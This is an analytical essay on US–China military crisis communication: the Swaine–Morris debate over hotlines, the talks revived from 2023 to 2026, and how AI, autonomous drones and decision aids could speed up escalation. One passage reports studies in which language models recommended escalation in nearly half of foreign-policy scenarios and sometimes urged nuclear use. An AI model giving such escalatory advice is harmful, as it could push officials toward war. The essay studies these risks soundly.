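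If Beijing won't cooperate, Swaine wants Washington to adopt the guidelines alone and set up its own group of trained crisis advisers. They would report to the National Security Council's senior director for Asia in normal times, and to the national security adviser or the deputy in a crisis. Morris and Marcrum recommend nearly the same thing for the US bureaucracy. Swaine and Morris disagree about Chinese intentions, but neither bases this recommendation on a theory of them. Swaine also warns that small, close-knit teams working under time pressure are prone to groupthink, citing the Bay of Pigs and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A well-rehearsed chain of command could make that problem worse unless someone in it is assigned to disagree.

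### What to do while nobody answers

Swaine and Morris differ most over how Washington should behave during the first hours of Chinese silence. Swaine would have it wait, while Morris would have it show resolve and contest the blame. In one of his guidelines, Swaine advises officials not to assume that a failure to respond to early contact is hostile. He thinks Chinese leaders will not reply until they have agreed on how the crisis began, what line to take and what outcome they want. That last point brings him closer to Morris, since leaders who are deciding what outcome they want are also working out a bargaining position.

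Contesting the blame early could backfire. Swaine advises against pressing for a call between the two presidents before the Chinese side has decided how to respond, because doing so can push China's president into an accusatory position that is hard to abandon. An immediate public argument about fault might well have the same effect, since one of the first things Chinese leaders try to establish is who is to blame. But if Washington stays quiet, Beijing's version of events will be public a day before Washington's.

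Showing resolve carries a bigger risk. Swaine describes a "commitment trap", in which each side keeps escalating to test the other's resolve until its leaders have made threats or demands they can't easily take back. If Morris is right about Beijing, China already uses crisis communication this way, and following his advice would mean the United States does the same. Morris could fairly reply that sending a firm message by phone is much safer than sending it by aircraft carrier. But Swaine finds that Chinese leaders treat the movements of American forces as the most credible signal and may discount what diplomats tell them.

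In the simulation Swaine describes, the American team moved a carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines. The Chinese team mistook this restraint for preparations for combat, because they thought the ship was now better placed to strike and harder to hit. If a withdrawal can look threatening, a deployment meant to show resolve will probably look worse.

Which mistake does more harm depends on the crisis. Waiting after an accident does fairly little harm. In 2001 and 2009 officials were talking after about a day, and neither incident led to fighting. If the PLA were beginning a blockade of Taiwan, waiting a day could be very dangerous, and Morris's advice would look much better. Swaine explicitly assumes in his manual that neither side is deliberately seeking a military conflict. Effective control, as Morris describes it, extends to deliberate attacks. So each man's advice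 suits the kind of crisis he has in mind, but an official in Washington might not know for some hours which kind it was.

The evidence favours Swaine, at least for hotline calls. Li Zuocheng took General Milley's calls, which offered reassurance. If Chinese officers came to expect American warnings, they would have one more reason not to pick up. A caller can both warn and reassure, by stating what the United States will defend and adding that it is not about to attack. Swaine regards reassurance as a necessary part of deterrence. Morris and Marcrum set resolve against "trying to resolve the problem", which makes the two sound more opposed than they need to be.

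### The talks since December 2023

The military talks that resumed after the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023 have continued under Donald Trump. In late July 2026, Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, said communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years", Robson reported in Stars and Stripes.

Smith was speaking at a Chinese embassy party for the PLA's 99th anniversary, and he credited Hegseth with repairing a "once broken" channel. The break of 2022–23 was easy to improve on, and the repair had begun more than a year before Hegseth took over. Paul Buchanan, a security analyst, told Robson that Trump's toughness on trade may have made room for military cooperation because "power respects power". Morris might like that explanation, but it can't account for talks that resumed under Biden. At the same party, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng,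 welcomed the improvement and then named four "red lines" that Washington should not challenge, including Taiwan.

There is no evidence in the revived talks that the Pentagon took Morris's advice. Austin was already pressing the PLA for more crisis communication before Morris and Marcrum published. Smith also described the new approach as having a "genuine interest in de-escalation", the attitude Morris and Marcrum wanted American officials to give up. Swaine's programme has fared little better. Trump and Xi have both endorsed "constructive strategic stability", a Chinese phrase, but Swaine complained in October that neither government had publicly tied specific political assurances to restraint the other could verify.

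The crisis communications working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side. Her counterpart was Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy director of the bureau for the Americas and Oceania in the PLA's international cooperation office. According to Newsroom America, they discussed "additional channels" for managing a crisis. Both officials prepare arrangements, and neither is the person a defence secretary would need to reach after a collision. Washington calls the meeting annual, but China's defence ministry called this one the fourth. If the count starts in October 2020, the group has met four times in six years.

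A reporter asked the ministry about rumours that the US defence secretary and the head of the American command in the Pacific might soon visit China. Its spokesperson, Chen Xi, neither confirmed nor denied them, saying only that the two sides were coordinating on dialogues at different levels.

Two weeks later the two militaries held their annual MMCA session in Shanghai, from 18 to 20 November, together with the year's second working group meeting on maritime safety. They exchanged ideas on topics for the 2027 working group, according to China Military's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), they agreed on the topics. If they did agree, that is a small improvement on December 2020, when the PLA did not attend after a dispute over the agenda. The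 newspaper, which the Communist Party controls, also quoted a Chinese expert who said, much as an American official might say of guardrails, that good communication and emergency mechanisms could stop an unexpected incident from escalating.

None of these meetings took place during a crisis, so they can't test Morris's main claim. He and Marcrum predicted that Beijing would not use a hotline to calm a crisis, not that it would refuse to hold talks. Talks that stop when relations are bad and resume when they improve are consistent with their view that politics comes first in Beijing, though most of their critics would accept that too.

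### The unsigned memorandum

The most concrete result of the revival so far is a promise by the two militaries to finish a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It appears in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a Chinese government text printed by China Military after Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The eight numbered results include a channel for AI incidents, while the military promise is in an unnumbered paragraph at the end.

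ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments said they would speed up the work, but called the Chinese statement "light on details". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on military dialogue and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

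The two militaries do not appear to have signed the memorandum by late November. Neither government mentioned it in its account of the working group's meeting, although the meeting was the obvious place to negotiate it. On 15 November the Russian magazine *Profile*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, said the two sides were trying to reach an agreement before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks. If this second-hand report is right, the delay came from Washington, where Morris and Marcrum had said the coordination problem lay.

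Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) summarised the results of the 19 November Shenzhen meeting as agreements on energy and nuclear risks. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug, but reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open. Naval officers met in Shanghai that week and reviewed an older memorandum on rules of behaviour when ships and aircraft meet.

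Signing a new memorandum would not by itself answer Morris's objection. The militaries already have a written procedure for urgent calls, but Chinese officers still have to wait for the Party's approval. A new memorandum could change that only if it let a named officer on each side immediately share a few agreed facts, such as whether a crew is alive and whether more forces are on their way. Chinese leaders would have to authorize this in advance, and the September statement contains no sign that they have.

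## What the argument implies when AI speeds up a crisis

Morris has written about AI mainly to say that outsiders know too little about how the PLA plans to use it. In his July 2026 article on Chinese military studies, he says the PLA is training for AI, autonomous systems and hypersonic weapons, but that it is "largely unknown" how these fit into its strategy and campaign planning. The PLA's one authoritative public textbook on campaigns dates from 2006 and does not cover AI. The Central Military Commission issued guidelines on joint operations in 2020 but has not released the full text. At a recent unofficial dialogue, PLA participants suggested to Morris that no new edition of *Science of Military Strategy* was coming.

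Morris has seen the effects in wargames. Colleagues playing China have proposed attacking Japanese or Philippine civilians, or launching a pre-emptive nuclear strike, early in a conflict. Morris thinks these moves contradict both Chinese doctrine and China's record, and that the players were imagining what Americans would do in China's place. He proposes reviving the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which sold translations of foreign media to American researchers during the Cold War. Its successor belongs to the CIA, and public access ended between 2013 and 2016. Morris wants Congress to move the successor to the Library of Congress and open it to vetted universities, non-profits and think tanks. He argues that AI translation won't replace the service, because people still have to tell authoritative guidance from speculative commentary.

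In their newsletter *PLA Watch #18*, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) describe PLA writers who want AI to shorten command timelines so that commanders can act before an adversary does. The same writers insist on human control and warn that repeated machine errors could undermine a commander's authority. When China's defence ministry criticised American use of AI in battle that March, Morris and his colleagues called the criticism hypocritical because the PLA is developing similar capabilities.

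None of these passages applies Morris's argument about hotlines to AI. He was writing about generals who don't answer the phone, and he might not agree with every attempt to extend his argument to AI.

### How AI could speed up escalation

One danger is a false warning. In CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022), Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describes a hypothetical case in which a Chinese early-warning system wrongly reports an American surprise attack and Beijing launches what it believes is a counterattack. A phone call could prevent this, but only if someone answered in time and Chinese leaders believed the American caller over their own system.

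Autonomous ships and aircraft could also act before any commander knows. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides an AI-powered crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A technical fault or a government's decision starts the crisis, a machine acts, its action causes harm, and the injured state responds. If that state responds with more AI-enabled systems, one of them can fail too and start the sequence again.

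Software that advises commanders could shorten the time they spend thinking. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The requests included decision-support systems and reflected a wish to speed up military decisions. A commander who expects the other side to decide in minutes has good reason to do the same. In *PLA Watch*, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2025) noticed a similar pressure without AI. The PLA was trying to reduce Taiwan's warning time, so Taiwan was shortening its response cycle, which raised the risk that routine activity would set off a faster defensive reaction.

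It is unclear how far the PLA has got with any of this. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how widely its forces use AI. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, find that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise that AI may create weaknesses an adversary could exploit.

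CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, offers some evidence of how AI models respond when asked for advice in a crisis. Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI gave several models foreign-policy scenarios with choices about escalation, intervention, cooperation and crisis management, and collected 66,473 data points. The Chinese model Qwen2 picked the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time. Two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were about as escalatory, followed by China's DeepSeek. Some models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, France or Britain than to Russia or China.

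A follow-up study tested seven American and Chinese models on nuclear decisions. DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 percent of the time. DeepSeek and Qwen threatened nuclear use in around 20 percent of cases, more often than the other models.

These figures are a reason to test models before officers rely on them, but they don't predict how a crisis would go. Qwen2, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are old models by late 2026 standards. Jensen and Atalan give no rate for human officials facing the same choices, so it is hard to say whether 45 percent is high. People can favor escalation too, as Morris's colleagues did in a wargame when they wanted to start with nuclear strikes. For the conventional results, the article's emphasis on Chinese models is a little unfair, because two American models did about as badly.

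Chinese experts have similar fears. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare. He found that many Chinese defence experts worry about rapid, uncontrollable escalation, possibly including nuclear escalation. This is decent evidence that the fear isn't just something Beijing professes to foreigners. But the people who write these articles don't decide whether to take an American call.

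### A collision with a drone

Suppose an autonomous Chinese drone is shadowing an American patrol plane off Hainan and clips its wing. The drone falls into the sea, and the damaged plane heads for the nearest friendly runway. This example is modeled on the EP-3 collision of 2001, with a machine in place of the Chinese pilot, and does not come from Morris.

On the American side, the crew that felt the impact radios its base, which tells Indo-Pacific Command, which tells the Pentagon and the National Security Council. The White House might know about the collision within half an hour, but it would not know whether anyone had ordered the drone to fly so close.

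The Chinese report begins when operators on the ground lose the drone's signal. They must work out from its last position, and perhaps some video, whether the Americans rammed it, jammed it or got in its way. Their commander, who has an obvious reason to blame the American pilot, informs the theatre command, which informs the Joint Staff Department and the Central Military Commission in Beijing. Party leaders then have to approve what anyone may tell the Americans. AI could get the data to Beijing in minutes, but the leaders would still have to agree on what they want.

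If other drones nearby can react to a collision within a minute, by closing in or jamming, several more incidents could occur before either capital had heard of the first. If staff officers with decision aids produce a new set of options every hour, and the two sides don't speak for 24 hours, as in 2001, each could go through 24 rounds of moves before the first conversation. The numbers are only illustrative, but the DTL procedure would permit a delay that long. In 2001 the American plane was on the ground in Hainan, and no machine was going to act on its own while officials waited.

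AI might shorten Beijing's silence if slow staff work is the cause. If Chinese leaders are holding out for a stronger bargaining position, as Morris believes, better data won't make them answer the hotline. But if Beijing talks once it fears losing control, as the doctrine of effective control seems to imply, drones doing things nobody ordered might make it talk sooner.

Of Morris's proposals, only the rehearsed chain of command in Washington would save much time in the first hours. Officials could decide beforehand what American drones in the area should do after a collision. The sensible default is probably to back off and not fire. Showing resolve would save no time and might send more aircraft into the same airspace. Agreed definitions and a translation service could help officers interpret what they see, but only if both were ready before the collision.

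None of this gets a Chinese officer to answer the phone any sooner, so it may be better to slow down the AI systems. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who responds to Sisson in the same publication, suggests that both countries require a human to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters such as air intercepts. The rule would not have prevented the collision, since nobody fired, but it could stop the next drone from firing while China isn't answering. Washington could adopt the rule alone. Kahl admits that outsiders can hardly tell which drones carry AI, so neither side could easily check whether the other was complying.

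He also wants the two governments to agree on ways to verify voices and text on their crisis channels, and to promise not to use AI to imitate each other's communications. After a day without contact, an American official would want to be sure that the voice on the line was really the general's.

### The channel for AI incidents

The two governments have begun setting up their own arrangement. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where US officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. After the summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The next exchange was due by November. Lonergan (2026),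 in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements include no way to enforce or verify them. She thinks it more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

The DTL procedure is voluntary too, and Morris would presumably first ask who answers the new channel. A treasury secretary and a vice premier did the preparatory work, and neither commands military forces. Allen warns that China's foreign ministry can't reliably speak for the PLA. If the channel ends at a civilian ministry, the PLA would have to tell the ministry about the drone collision before the ministry could tell Washington. That could take longer than a call on the DTL.

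The content of the message is an even bigger problem. To report the collision as an AI incident, a Chinese official would have to say that a PLA machine had malfunctioned. That is close to admitting fault, just when, on Morris's account, Beijing is trying to blame Washington. American officials would dislike making such a report too. The channel should work better for incidents that neither government caused, such as criminals using an AI model to attack banks in both countries. The Chinese account of the summit refers to jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI", which suggests that Beijing is comfortable with such cases.

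Analysts disagree about how much to seek from US–China talks on AI. Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* proposes an AI emergency hotline. Morris's argument suggests that such a hotline would achieve little. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* is closer to his pessimism. It judges a proposed "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines too ambitious for the next phase of talks.

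### Promises of human control

Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of the September 2026 summit said more broadly that "AI must be kept under human control". After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the Chinese side again said AI should stay "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

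"Involved" is a weak word, and even "control" may mean little in practice. Sun Chenghao, another respondent to Sisson, notes that in many systems that nominally keep a human in charge, the human often only gives formal approval. The PLA's own newspaper has discussed the problem in some detail. Morris and Gao (2025), in *PLA Watch*, summarise a commentary that called for human verification in some situations before a humanoid robot could use lethal force. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the newspaper's promise about commanders can be kept.

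Human control also doesn't speed up communication, because PLA officers still need the Party's approval before they can talk. In a crisis, the promise of human control is useful only if it keeps the machines from acting while those officers wait. A pledge about nuclear launch does this for the worst case, but neither that pledge nor a general statement about AI includes instructions for a drone operator off Hainan.

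### A proposal modelled on the maritime talks

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose something more detailed than the September announcement. They want a standing dialogue based on experience with the MMCA, the maritime safety talks, because they think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. It would have four functions:

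- developing shared definitions of AI risks and incidents
- exchanging information routinely on risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting up procedures for notifying the other side of an incident
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

Technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists would sit in subgroups covering both military and civilian AI. Godek and Elmgren would adapt the MMCA, the DPCT and the DTL for military AI in the physical world, which would include the drone.

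The MMCA is a mixed precedent, since its talks broke down in 2020 and 2022 but resumed both times. By Morris's reasoning, the notification procedures are the weakest of the four functions, because they require someone in Beijing who is willing and allowed to send a message during the crisis. An adapted DTL would keep its old problems. Definitions and reviews don't need a quick answer. A review held six months after the collision could still establish why the drone flew so close, and engineers could then change its software.

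### Whether the PLA will talk about AI

Jacob Stokes, who co-wrote the earlier survey of hotlines, is fairly optimistic. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026), he and Daniel Remler call military AI the "most tractable" of the AI issues between the United States and China. Both countries want to avoid unintended escalation, whereas they compete over AI markets and distrust each other over Chinese surveillance. Stokes and Remler also think talks can carry firm messages and strengthen deterrence, a point that should appeal to Morris.

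The Chinese complaint that hotlines give cover to American operations may not apply to talks about false warnings or faulty decision aids, which is a further reason for optimism. Such talks don't obviously make it safer for the United States to fly near Hainan, so the PLA could accept them without seeming to endorse the flights. The Party also has its own motive for holding them, since a weapon that acts without orders weakens its control over the army. Lonergan notes that China sees AI's security risks partly as risks to the regime and the Party.

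But the complaint does apply to cases like the drone collision. Rules that made such encounters safer would also make American reconnaissance safer, and Chinese officers who think uncertainty deters Washington might prefer to keep the Americans unsure of what a Chinese drone will do.

The record of US–China talks on AI is also poor. Allen disclosed that while he was at the Pentagon's AI centre, the Defense Department twice asked to discuss AI risks with the Chinese military, which both times refused to put the subject on the agenda. He thought Beijing was already getting credit abroad for calling for dialogue, without having to take part. His account is from 2022, and the two presidents have since agreed to talk about AI. But Xiao (2026) reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the official AI dialogue of May 2024 was not followed by another for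 more than two years. Purges may make Chinese officers even more cautious. Morris, M'Ba and Ho (2026) report in *PLA Watch #27* that the Party's Central Committee formalised the removal of 16 senior officers that autumn.

A new dispute over Taiwan could end the AI dialogue even if it were kept civilian. During the August 2022 dispute, Beijing suspended talks on climate and narcotics along with the military ones. It therefore makes sense to begin with measures that would remain useful after a suspension. If the two militaries had already agreed that a drone should withdraw after a collision and wait for a human order, their forces could follow that rule even if Beijing stopped answering calls.
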